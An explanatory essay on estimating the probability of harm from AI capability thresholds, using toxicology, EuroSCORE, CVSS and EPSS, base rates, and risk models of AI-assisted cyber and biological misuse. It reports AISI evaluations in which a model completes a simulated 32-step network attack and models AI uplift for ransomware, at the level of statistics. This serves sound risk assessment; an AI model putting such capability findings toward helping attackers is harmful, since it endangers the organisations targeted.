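A capability threshold for an AI model is similar to a reference dose. Both mark a level that calls for action, and people set both without knowing exactly how likely harm is above or below that level. This analogy is not an established method in either field, but it helps show what a developer would need to estimate the probability of harm.

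| Ingredient | Reference dose | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A specified harm | an effect seen in a study, such as liver damage | usually a scenario, such as help with a biological weapon |
| A level that triggers action | yes | yes |
| A safety margin | uncertainty factors, usually 3 or 10 each | sometimes, such as an early-warning line |
| Data linking the level to harm | animal or human studies at several doses | tests of ability, which don't measure harm |
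| Exposure | enters through the quotient | not part of the threshold |
| Differences in vulnerability | a factor of 10, or a distribution | not part of the threshold |
| Share of people harmed, with a confidence level | only in the probabilistic version | no |

The biggest gap is the lack of data on harm. A toxicologist raises the dose and counts how many animals fall ill, while a developer testing increasingly capable models counts only how many tasks each one completes. The results can show that a model has passed the threshold but not how much more harm to expect from it, just as measuring the concentration of a new substance doesn't show how poisonous it is.

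Exposure is easier to estimate, since a developer can count users and knows what access they have. But multiplying or dividing a capability score by the number of users would only produce something like an RSEI score, which might rank releases sensibly without being a probability.

For AI, the counterpart of a tolerance distribution would describe how well different targets can withstand an attack and how much help different attackers need. An attacker whom a bank would easily stop might succeed against a hospital with old software. Two models that pass the same threshold could differ as much as substances A and B if one helps mostly against well-defended targets and the other mostly against weak ones.

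The conditions for a hazard index also cast doubt on composite AI indices. Toxicologists try not to add the hazard quotients of a kidney poison and a liver poison, because the sum doesn't measure the risk to either organ. An index that averages scores for cyber attacks and biological weapons combines dangers that have even less in common.

Capability thresholds can still be useful, just as reference doses have guided decisions for decades without being probabilities. Koessler and colleagues defend capability thresholds on the grounds that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to replace them. Many toxicologists defend the factor of 10 in much the same way. But toxicologists had comparable data on hundreds of chemicals, so they could check their factors afterwards and use what they learned to estimate the range for a new chemical. AI developers have only a few generations of models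 and very little data on the harm each has caused.

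## Converting a score to a probability with records of past outcomes

Toxicologists can quantify harm because they have studies in which some of the animals or workers were harmed. With similar evidence, an analyst can convert almost any score into a probability, even one that only ranks cases. The analyst needs a record of cases that were scored in advance and whether each one then ended in harm.

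### Fitting a curve and testing it

Suppose assessors gave 800 software agents a danger level before deployment, and then counted how many caused a security incident within a year. (The figures are invented.)

| Level | Agents | Agents with an incident | Observed frequency | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Moderate | 200 | 6 | 3% | 2.5% |
| High | 200 | 4 | 2% | 2.5% |
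| Critical | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% |

The observed frequencies are rough probabilities, but "moderate" agents had a slightly higher incident rate than "high" ones, probably by chance. Isotonic regression finds the curve that best fits the data without falling as the score rises. Here it merges "moderate" and "high", which gives 10 incidents in 400 agents. It uses only the order of the levels, so coding them 1, 2, 10 and 100 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives the same result.

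Logistic regression assumes a particular S-shaped curve instead:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bx)}}$$

where $x$ is the score, and the analyst chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the record. Each extra point multiplies the odds of harm, $p/(1-p)$, by the same amount. Because there are only two numbers to estimate, this method can work with fewer cases. But it depends on how the levels are coded, so it brings back the assumption about equal steps. The difference is that the analyst can now check the assumption against outcomes.

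The check should use new cases, preferably later ones. A reliability diagram groups these cases by predicted probability and plots the observed frequency of harm in each group against the average prediction. If the predictions are good, the points lie close to the diagonal. If 35 out of 100 cases with predictions of about 20% end in harm, the point for that group is well above the diagonal and the predictions are too low.

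A score can rank cases well and still give the wrong probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Halving every predicted probability doesn't change it, so a high value isn't evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

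### Heart surgery and the EuroSCORE

The EuroSCORE estimates a patient's chance of dying after heart surgery. Nashef, Roques and colleagues derived it from 13,302 patients and tested it on another 1,497 in *European system for cardiac operative risk evaluation (EuroSCORE)* (1999). They fitted a logistic regression and simplified it into points that a doctor could add up at the bedside. The score uses 17 factors. For example, a patient gets 1 point for being female, 1 for every five years (or part of five years) over 60, and 3 for an earlier heart operation. Doctors were to read the total as an "approximate percentage predicted mortality".

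The points can be converted to probabilities because there are records of how many patients died in each point range. Most danger levels lack such records. Of the patients with 0 to 2 points, 0.8% died, compared with 3.0% of those with 3 to 5 points and 11.2% of those with 6 or more.

Adding points is inaccurate for the sickest patients, because in a logistic regression each factor multiplies the odds of death. An earlier heart operation multiplies them by about 2.7, which raises a 1% risk to 2.7% and a 40% risk to about 65%. The additive score adds 3 points in both cases. Roques, Michel and colleagues (2003) acknowledged in *The logistic EuroSCORE* that the additive score tends to underestimate risk in some very high-risk groups, and they published the full formula for hospitals that had computers to run it.

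The table applies the published formulas to two invented patients. The first is a 72-year-old woman who has had heart surgery before and needs a routine bypass. The second is the same except that she needs the operation in an emergency, is already in a critical condition, and has a badly weakened heart after a recent heart attack.

| | Points (1999) | Logistic formula (2003) | EuroSCORE II (2012) |
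|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patient | 7 | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Emergency patient | 17 | 68% | 30% |

The first two columns match for the routine patient but differ by a factor of four for the other. Both logistic estimates are lower in the last column because heart surgery had become much safer by then.

Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012), in *EuroSCORE II*, collected data on 22,381 patients from 154 hospitals in 43 countries over twelve weeks in 2010. Of these patients, 3.9% died in hospital. The old points score predicted 5.8%. The logistic formula, which corrected the error for the sickest patients, predicted 7.57%, so it was less accurate on average. Both still ranked patients well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would not have noticed that they predicted too many deaths.

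A new formula, fitted to about three-quarters of the patients, predicted that 3.95% of the remaining 5,553 would die, and 4.18% did. The fit was better in some risk groups than in others. When 15,952 patients were divided into ten groups by predicted risk, the highest-risk group had 280 deaths against 283 expected, but one low-risk group had 5 against about 17.

The result also depends on what counts as a death from surgery. EuroSCORE II covers only deaths in the hospital that did the operation, because many hospitals lacked information on what happened to patients later. When the death rate in that hospital is about 4%, including deaths elsewhere within 30 days adds about 0.6 percentage points, and extending the period to 90 days adds about another 0.9 points.

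A formula that is accurate across 43 countries can be inaccurate in one place. *EuroSCORE or regional system for cardiac operative risk evaluation?* studied a hospital population in which 3.45% of patients died, while EuroSCORE II predicted 2.12%. Errors in different risk groups can also cancel out in the overall result. *Validation of EuroSCORE II in atrial fibrillation heart surgery patients* used a Polish registry and found 1.03 deaths for each one predicted, but the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 1.16 across five risk groups.

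These errors can change treatment. Some published reports suggested that patients with severe narrowing of the aortic valve might be inoperable if their logistic score was above 20%. *The European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation (EuroSCORE) is not appropriate* argues against refusing surgery on that basis. Among its Canadian patients, 56% of those with scores above 20% were alive five years after the operation, compared with 82% of the others. The score did identify sicker people, but that doesn't justify treating 20% as their actual risk or denying them surgery.

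### Software flaws, CVSS and EPSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst records facts such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much damage it would allow, and a formula turns them into a base score. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* from FIRST, the nonprofit that maintains the system, the payment card industry began requiring merchants that process card payments in 2007 to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

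Many people used the base score as a measure of risk, so FIRST added a section to the guide headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) repeats the warning for the base score. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* also warns that CVSS isn't a measure of risk. The database's staff assume the worst when details are missing, so they give a flaw a 10 if the vendor reveals nothing about it. A high score can therefore reflect a lack of information, as a high hazard quotient can.

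FIRST also hosts the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which, unlike CVSS, is meant to give a probability. The first version used logistic regression on 16 facts about a flaw to predict whether attackers would exploit it within a year of publication. It could run in a spreadsheet, and it did better than severity scores. On the test data in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have meant fixing 2,773 flaws. Using EPSS to choose which flaws to fix would have caught the same share of the exploited ones with 1,091 fixes.

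Later versions predict exploitation within 30 days because users, who plan repairs about a month ahead, found a one-year forecast impractical. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3, which uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, including whether attack code is public and how often people mention it on Twitter. The researchers fitted version 3 to data up to October 2022, calculated a probability for each flaw on 1 December, and compared the results with the attacks recorded over the next 30 days. Their reliability diagram shows that the predicted probabilities were close to the proportions of flaws attacked.

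The model's reported Brier score is 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if an attack happened and 0 if it didn't. It is low partly because attackers targeted only about 4% of the flaws that month. Giving every flaw a probability of 4% would have scored about 0.04, and the model reduced that error by about 60%.

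Jacobs and colleagues estimate the probability of any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw, even if the attempt failed or the target didn't have the flaw. They suggest combining the probabilities for all the flaws on a particular computer to find the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them. For ten independent flaws at 2% each, this gives 18%, but that is the chance that sensors somewhere in the world will record an attempt on at least one of the ten. The chance that someone attacks this particular computer could be far lower.

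#### How well each score predicts attacks

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares CVSS with the fourth version of EPSS, from 2025. The company develops the model. It set the EPSS cut-off to catch roughly the same share of attacked flaws as a CVSS cut-off of 7:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of those attacked within 30 days | Share of attacked flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
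| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | about 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS v4 | 6% | 47% | roughly the same |

The CVSS rule catches three-quarters of the attacked flaws mainly because it covers half of all flaws. Fixing a random half of all flaws would catch half of the attacked ones.

EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 for ranking attacked flaws above the rest, while version 4 scored 0.514, both on data from May 2026. A random ranking would score about 0.025. The company gives no CVSS result for that test. On what appears to be the same measure, Jacobs and colleagues found 0.78 for version 3 and 0.05 for CVSS in December 2022, when a random ranking would have scored about 0.04. Version 5 isn't necessarily worse than version 3, because the two tests used different data and a smaller share of flaws came under attack in the later one.

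All these figures come from the developers. In a criticism published by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, a member of the EPSS working group called the process "opaque" and complained that the group has no formal oversight of the model. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't share the data or code, but that anyone can download the scores for any past day. So outsiders with their own records of attacks can test the calibration without seeing how the model works.

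Like the EuroSCORE, EPSS needs refitting. Empirical Security found that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years. Refitting alone can change a score. *CVE-2026-5213*, a cvelogic page that tracks one flaw, records a jump from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 came out. The new model is a more likely cause than an eighteenfold increase in danger. A company that fixes every flaw above a set probability should therefore review its cut-off with each new version.

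Even a well-calibrated EPSS score does not measure how bad an attack would be. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) reports that defenders often use CVSS for severity and EPSS for likelihood.

### Base rates

The probability that a warning is right depends on the base rate, or how often the event happens in the relevant population before anyone considers the score. Suppose a test gives a warning for 90% of harmful cases (its sensitivity) and for 10% of harmless ones (its false positive rate).

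If 1 case in 10 is harmful, then 100 out of 1,000 are harmful and 90 of those trigger a warning. So do 90 of the 900 harmless cases, and a warning is right 50% of the time. If only 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, then 10,000 cases include 10 harmful ones, 9 of which trigger a warning. But so do 999 harmless ones, so a warning is right in 9 cases out of 1,008, or about 0.9%. In general,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1 - b)}$$

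where $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false positive rate and $b$ the base rate.

The figures for the CVSS rule imply a base rate of about 4% and a false positive rate of about 50%. Given these rates and the rule's sensitivity of 74.6%, a score of 7 or more (officially labelled "high" or "critical") raises the probability of an attack within 30 days from about 4% to only about 6%.

Test sets can mislead for the same reason, since they usually contain a much larger share of harmful cases than real use does. Suppose a developer tests a filter for weapons requests on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and it again flags 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Nine out of ten warnings in the test are right. But if only one prompt in a million is harmful in real use, about one warning in 111,000 will be right. The filter may still be useful if a warning leads to a quick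 second check, but a warning alone is far too little evidence to accuse a user.

When only the base rate changes, the analyst can put the new base rate into the formula without refitting anything. This requires a good estimate of the new rate, and it doesn't help if the sensitivity or false positive rate has changed too.

### Catastrophic harm from AI

There have been too few AI catastrophes, if any, to fit a curve from scores to probabilities. With no events in the record, both isotonic and logistic regression give a probability of zero at every score, which is not a safe estimate.

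An upper bound is still possible. If each release independently has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance that $n$ releases all pass without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 100 comparable releases without a catastrophe mean only that the rate is probably below about 3% per release. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe, or 300 years at 100 releases a year.

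Counting uses instead of releases gives a much smaller upper bound on the probability of harm per use, since a popular model may be used billions of times. But that bound holds only if the uses are independent, and they aren't if harm depends on a hidden flaw or on one determined group of attackers.

Most past releases also aren't comparable, because earlier models were weaker. If only ten of the 100 releases were similar enough to count, the bound would rise to about 26%. The risk in heart surgery took some fifteen years to fall by about half, and EPSS version 3 lost little accuracy over two years. An AI developer may replace a model after a few months, before anyone has collected enough outcomes to calibrate its score.

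Risk scores for attacks present a difficulty that surgical scores such as the EuroSCORE don't, because attackers can react to them. Criminals can read a published score and move to a model or method rated as safe, or they can try to manipulate the inputs. Jacobs and colleagues did not filter out automated posts when they counted mentions of a flaw on Twitter, so someone with enough fake accounts might have changed its score. A curve fitted to last year's attacks may be wrong this year because attackers have changed their behavior in response to it.

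The hardest problem arises when the score triggers safeguards. For example, high-scoring models might cause serious harm in 20% of cases without safeguards and 1% with them, while low-scoring models cause it in 2%. If developers apply the safeguards to every high-scoring model, the record will show harm in 1% of cases for high scores and 2% for low ones. An analyst who fits a curve to this record will conclude that the score is useless or even backwards. Someone might then remove the safeguards and raise the risk from high-scoring models to 20%.

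Recording which safeguards each model had would help, but the records would still lack cases of high-scoring models without safeguards. Doctors face the same gap when they refuse to operate on patients whose risk score is above a cut-off, because nobody learns how those operations would have gone. For minor harms, a developer could fill the gap by withholding a safeguard from a random sample of uses, but nobody should do this with safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon.

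Without large incidents to calibrate a score on, an analyst could calibrate it on small ones and extend the curve. This resembles estimating the harm from low doses by drawing a straight line from high ones, except that the analyst extends the line towards more serious harm, where there are no outcomes to check it against. It is safer to use a risk model to estimate each step between a small incident and a catastrophe separately.

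### AI harms with usable records

Calibration can work for harms that happen often, if someone counts both the harms and the occasions when they could have happened. Attacks on known software flaws come close to meeting these conditions. By 2025, EPSS was receiving evidence of attacks on about 12,000 different flaws a month, and version 5 gives a probability each day for more than 318,000 flaws.

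AI may already affect this record. Empirical Security reports that Anthropic recommended EPSS to security teams preparing for AI to cause a surge in newly discovered flaws. If AI also helps attackers exploit more flaws, recorded attacks should start to exceed EPSS's predictions, and its developers could see this within a month or two and refit it. An analyst could also use the 2025 and 2026 data to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw that an AI system found, once the flaw is public. But the sensors don't record whether an attacker used AI, so these data alone can't show how many attacks an AI model with a given cyber score adds.

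Routine failures by AI agents are another good candidate. A developer could score the danger of each action before a coding agent takes it, then have people check a random sample of actions for damage such as deleted files or leaked passwords. Suppose reviewers find damage in 200 out of 50,000 sampled actions. The base rate is then 0.4%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.35% to 0.46%, and 200 events are enough to fit and test a simple curve relating scores to probabilities. The curve would give the probability that an action causes damage for that agent and those users, and the developer would have to repeat the work after a major update.

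Driverless car crashes are also suitable, because operators in the US must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator and can measure the distance driven. The severity and conditions of each crash still matter, since a scrape in a car park shouldn't count the same as a collision on a motorway.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database are much weaker evidence for this purpose. They gather reports of many kinds of harm, largely from the press, but usually don't record how many people used each system without trouble or what risk score it had beforehand. If such a collection lists more chatbot incidents in 2026 than in 2025, chatbots may have become more dangerous, more people may have used them, or journalists may have paid more attention.

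## Estimating the probability of harm from test results with a risk model

There is almost no data on the harms that developers worry about most, so there is little to calibrate a risk score against. An estimator can instead start with an AI model's test results and estimate how likely each later event needed to cause harm would be. Some of these estimates come from data, but most come from people's judgement.

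### What a test success rate measures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyber attack. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take people about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected database and groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

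That 30% is an estimate of a real probability, the chance that the model finishes this attack on this network. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% by a common approximation (Wilson's) and about 7% to 65% by a more cautious exact method.

AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also finished a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely because the older version had never finished that network.

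In the April test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but that doesn't mean it had a 69% chance of stealing the data. The seven unfinished attempts must have stopped after about 18 steps on average, and an attacker who stops there may not get any data.

In a chain this long, a small gain in the reliability of each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If every step had the same independent chance of success, 96.3% per step would give a 30% chance of finishing, and raising that to 97.3% would give 42%.

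### From a test rate to a year of attacks

AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but doesn't claim that it could successfully attack a well-defended one.

For the same ability to cause harm outside the test, several more things have to happen:

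1. Someone who wants to attack a company gets access to the model and gets round its safeguards.
2. The attacker, with or without the model's help, gets into the company's network.
3. The model completes the attack while defenders are looking for it.
4. The attacker does serious damage before the company can recover.

Suppose that all of this reduces the success rate by a factor of 1,000 (an invented figure), so that an attempt with a 30% chance of success in the test has a 0.03% chance of causing serious harm at a real target. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm in a year is about 0.6% with 20 attempts and about 45% with 2,000. The number of attempts depends on how many criminals are interested and what the attacks cost them, and AISI's test measures neither.

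How well the test result transfers to reality is also far less certain than the result itself. The table shows the yearly probability of harm at 2,000 attempts for the observed rate and both ends of the test's 95% interval, using three possible transfer rates.

| Transfer to real targets | Test rate 11% | Test rate 30% | Test rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
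| 1 in 100 | 89% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

AISI could narrow the range across each row by running the test a hundred times instead of ten, but the extra runs would not show which row is right.

### Building a risk model

A risk model replaces the single transfer rate with a chain of events that people can estimate separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, describes how to do this.

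The modelers start with a scenario that names an attacker, a target and a method. Standard lists of attackers, targets and methods for cyber attacks gave 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that past attacks or plausible uses of AI make important. They then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

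The success probability is itself a chain. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_{n-1})$$

When an attacker has more than one way through a step, the chance of getting through is the chance that at least one of them works. If the attacker can try both a fake email with a 20% chance of working and a software flaw with a 10% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 28\%$.

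The researchers estimate every quantity first for attackers without AI and then for attackers with it. The difference is the harm that AI adds. Here is an invented example for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 500 | 800 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of spreading, once in | 50% | 50% |
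| Chance of locking the files, after spreading | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 6% |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 48 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $96 million |

AI helps with only one step here and encourages 60% more attempts, but together these changes multiply the expected damage by 2.4.

Nobody knows such inputs exactly, so Murray and his co-authors ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. They fit a distribution to each answer and combine the inputs by Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random draws, as toxicologists do for uncertain doses. Each run uses a single expert's answers throughout, which preserves any tendency of that expert to overestimate or underestimate every input.

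The simulation's results are easy to misread. It varies the inputs but not the luck of a particular year, so the results show how uncertain the *average* yearly damage is. Murray and colleagues hope to support conclusions such as that, above some test score, "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". This is different from a 90% chance of a billion dollars of damage next year. If there were a 1% chance each year of a single attack costing $200 billion, the expected annual damage would be $2 billion, certainly above the threshold, yet 99 years in 100 would pass with no damage. To estimate the probability of a bad year, the simulation must also randomly draw how many attacks succeed and how much damage each one does. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events account for most of the damage.

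### Asking experts what a test score implies

No formula gives the effect of a test score on a step in the chain. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot in which security experts estimated this effect. The pilot used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with a useful measure of difficulty, the time the fastest human team needed to solve each one.

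In the scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a very large American company and installs malicious software. The experts estimated the chance of one step, that the group creates and deploys the software. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that chance at 25% without AI. The researchers then showed the experts five puzzles, with human solving times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked what the chance would be if that puzzle were the hardest the group's AI model could solve.

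The researchers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two left halfway through. Seven answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding what they were estimating. The workshop lasted two hours. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle to write down an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups, and revise it.

The experts put the probability at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The range is wide because the two groups disagreed. For a model that could solve the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, three experts in one group estimated 55–60%, and two in the other estimated 33%. The group with the higher estimates reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model.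 The other group thought the puzzles were too tidy to be good evidence about real malicious software, which involves many connected problems.

Discussion made each group look more certain than its members had been. In the higher group, the first estimates for that puzzle ranged from 40% to 60%. The result is perhaps better treated as two opinions than as five independent ones. Some participants also felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed their estimates up.

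The experts also had to assume that the criminals had access to the model. If only three groups in ten had access, a rise from 25% to 60% for those three would bring the average across all ten to just 35.5%. Using 60% in a risk model for a well-guarded system without adjusting it will therefore overstate the risk.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) rejected Cybench as an indicator because the top score on its puzzles had reached about 93%. On the pilot's mapping, that score puts today's best models in the 40–65% range. Such a high score also means that Cybench can't distinguish those models from more dangerous ones.

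Murray and colleagues concluded that more hacking puzzles wouldn't settle the experts' disagreement. They recommended uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without a model. This seems right, because the two groups agreed well enough about what the model could do but disagreed about how much it would help a criminal.

### Nine models of cyber attack

SaferAI's larger application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), presents nine risk models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The models use Cybench as well as BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

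The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. It had ten uncertain inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, explain them, discuss them with the others and revise them. To work at a larger scale, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

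According to the estimates, the AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In some, AI mainly attracted more attackers, and in others it mainly raised their chance of success or the damage they did. A test of hacking skill relates most directly to the chance of success, so a score based on it could miss much of the added risk.

In the ransomware scenario, the probabilities estimated by real experts and by AI-invented experts differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the AI's estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply along the chain, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the AI's. The other eight scenarios rely on the AI's estimates, so their risk figures may be too low.

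In the remaining two scenarios, AI appeared to *reduce* the risk. The simulated experts had argued that current tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But the researchers also found that the AI often gave a narrower range than the baseline estimate had. That can lower the average even when the best guess stays the same. The distribution they use for quantities has the mean

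$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. With a most likely value of 10 and a range from 0 to 100, the mean is about 23. If the range shrinks to 5–15, the mean falls to 10. An estimator could therefore make AI look protective merely by being more confident about it.

The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without looking at the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, and offer the numbers as a starting point for criticism.

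### An expected-harm figure built on assumptions

Anterola and colleagues used a similar structure in July 2026 to express different developers' capability thresholds in a common unit. For each type of attack $j$, they calculate

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_j$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ the harm from each success. They subtract the harm without AI, add up the differences across all types of attack, and multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. That factor is 1 for public access through the developer's interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

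For a model as capable as Mythos Preview with public access, their central estimate is $67.9 billion of added harm per year. The inputs have very different origins:

| Input | Origin |
|---|---|
| Total damage from cybercrime without AI, $500 billion a year | a published estimate with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Model's ability to complete an attack | results on AISI's 32-step network |
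| How the $500 billion divides among types of attack | the authors' own assumption |
| Extra attempts and successes due to AI | the authors' own assumption |
| Effect of each form of release | the authors' own assumption |

They label these assumptions as illustrative priors and want expert elicitation, incident data and audits to replace them. Their only firm claim is that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion a year. If the baseline were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the estimate would still be about $13.6 billion. If better defences cancelled out all the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, $18.25 billion of the central estimate would remain.

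These checks are reassuring about the inputs they vary, but the central estimate also implies that AI adds nearly 14% to the world's cybercrime damage, and that share rests on the paper's assumptions. The total would fall under $1 billion only if the share were below 0.2%, so the share could be more than 60 times too high without changing the comparison. A critic who thinks that most criminals will gain nothing from such a model could still reject the comparison.

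A more specific weakness is that the headline estimate takes the success probability for skilled criminal groups from AISI's network, where Mythos Preview's latest success rate was 60%. Anterola and colleagues get about 8% when they multiply separate probabilities for each phase of a ransomware attack. They present that calculation only as an illustration, partly because the phases come from a somewhat different kind of attack. But a risk model should account for a sevenfold gap between a test on an undefended network and an estimate for real targets.

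### Biological weapons: a forecast, a band or no number

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, but decline to give an expected-harm figure. Sophisticated biological attacks in modern times are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate a probability for each stage, but there are no recorded outcomes to check those estimates against.

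They also found no suitable test. A good test would cover the whole chain, still distinguish between the best models, and have the trust of the wider research community. Tests of biological knowledge mostly cover planning and design, where models already do very well, and there are few agreed tests for the hands-on stages. Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people come closest to covering the whole chain, but outsiders can't repeat them.

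This gap matters because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together. If a stage already has a 50% chance of success, AI can at most double the total risk by improving it, whereas raising a stage from 1% to 10% multiplies the total risk by ten. Scores on planning tests could therefore keep rising with little effect on the probability of an attack, while modest progress in laboratory automation might have a large effect.

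In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% per year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted a set of safeguards. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% amounts to about 3%, and an annual risk of 1.5% to about 14%.

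Unlike most risk scores, these forecasts name an event, a period and a condition. But they are degrees of belief and almost impossible to check. Even if an annual risk of 1.5% were exactly right, there would be an 86% chance of no such epidemic in ten years. The condition may already be met, since the best models in Anterola and colleagues' survey score about 52% on a virology troubleshooting test where human experts average about 22%. Even so, the forecasters might not give 1.5% today, because they may have imagined this ability arriving alongside different safeguards and tools.

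A third approach gives up precision but keeps the probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineers and ask assessors to choose a band, such as a range covering one power of ten, instead of a single figure. They argue that data on new or rare harms can't support anything finer. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the framework combines likelihood bands with bands for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a matrix with ten levels. It suggests estimating likelihood as

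$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Bands defined by odds have a stated meaning, so they avoid the main fault of the matrices that use codes from 1 to 5. But multiplying them produces a very wide range. If each of the three factors has a band spanning a power of ten, the product could fall anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 1,000. If errors in the three are unrelated and every point in a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of possible products span a factor of about 46. That might be narrow enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but it is too wide to show whether a safeguard has halved the risk.

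### How the chain can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps gives the probability of the whole attack if each one is conditional on success at the earlier steps, but experts may not give conditional probabilities. Suppose an attack has three steps, and 10% of attackers could succeed at each. If the steps are independent, one attacker in 1,000 completes all three. If instead the same skilled 10% succeed at every step and the rest fail at every step, one attacker in ten does. In that second case, an expert who gives 10% for each step, overlooking that only skilled attackers reach the later ones, makes the risk estimate 100 times too low.

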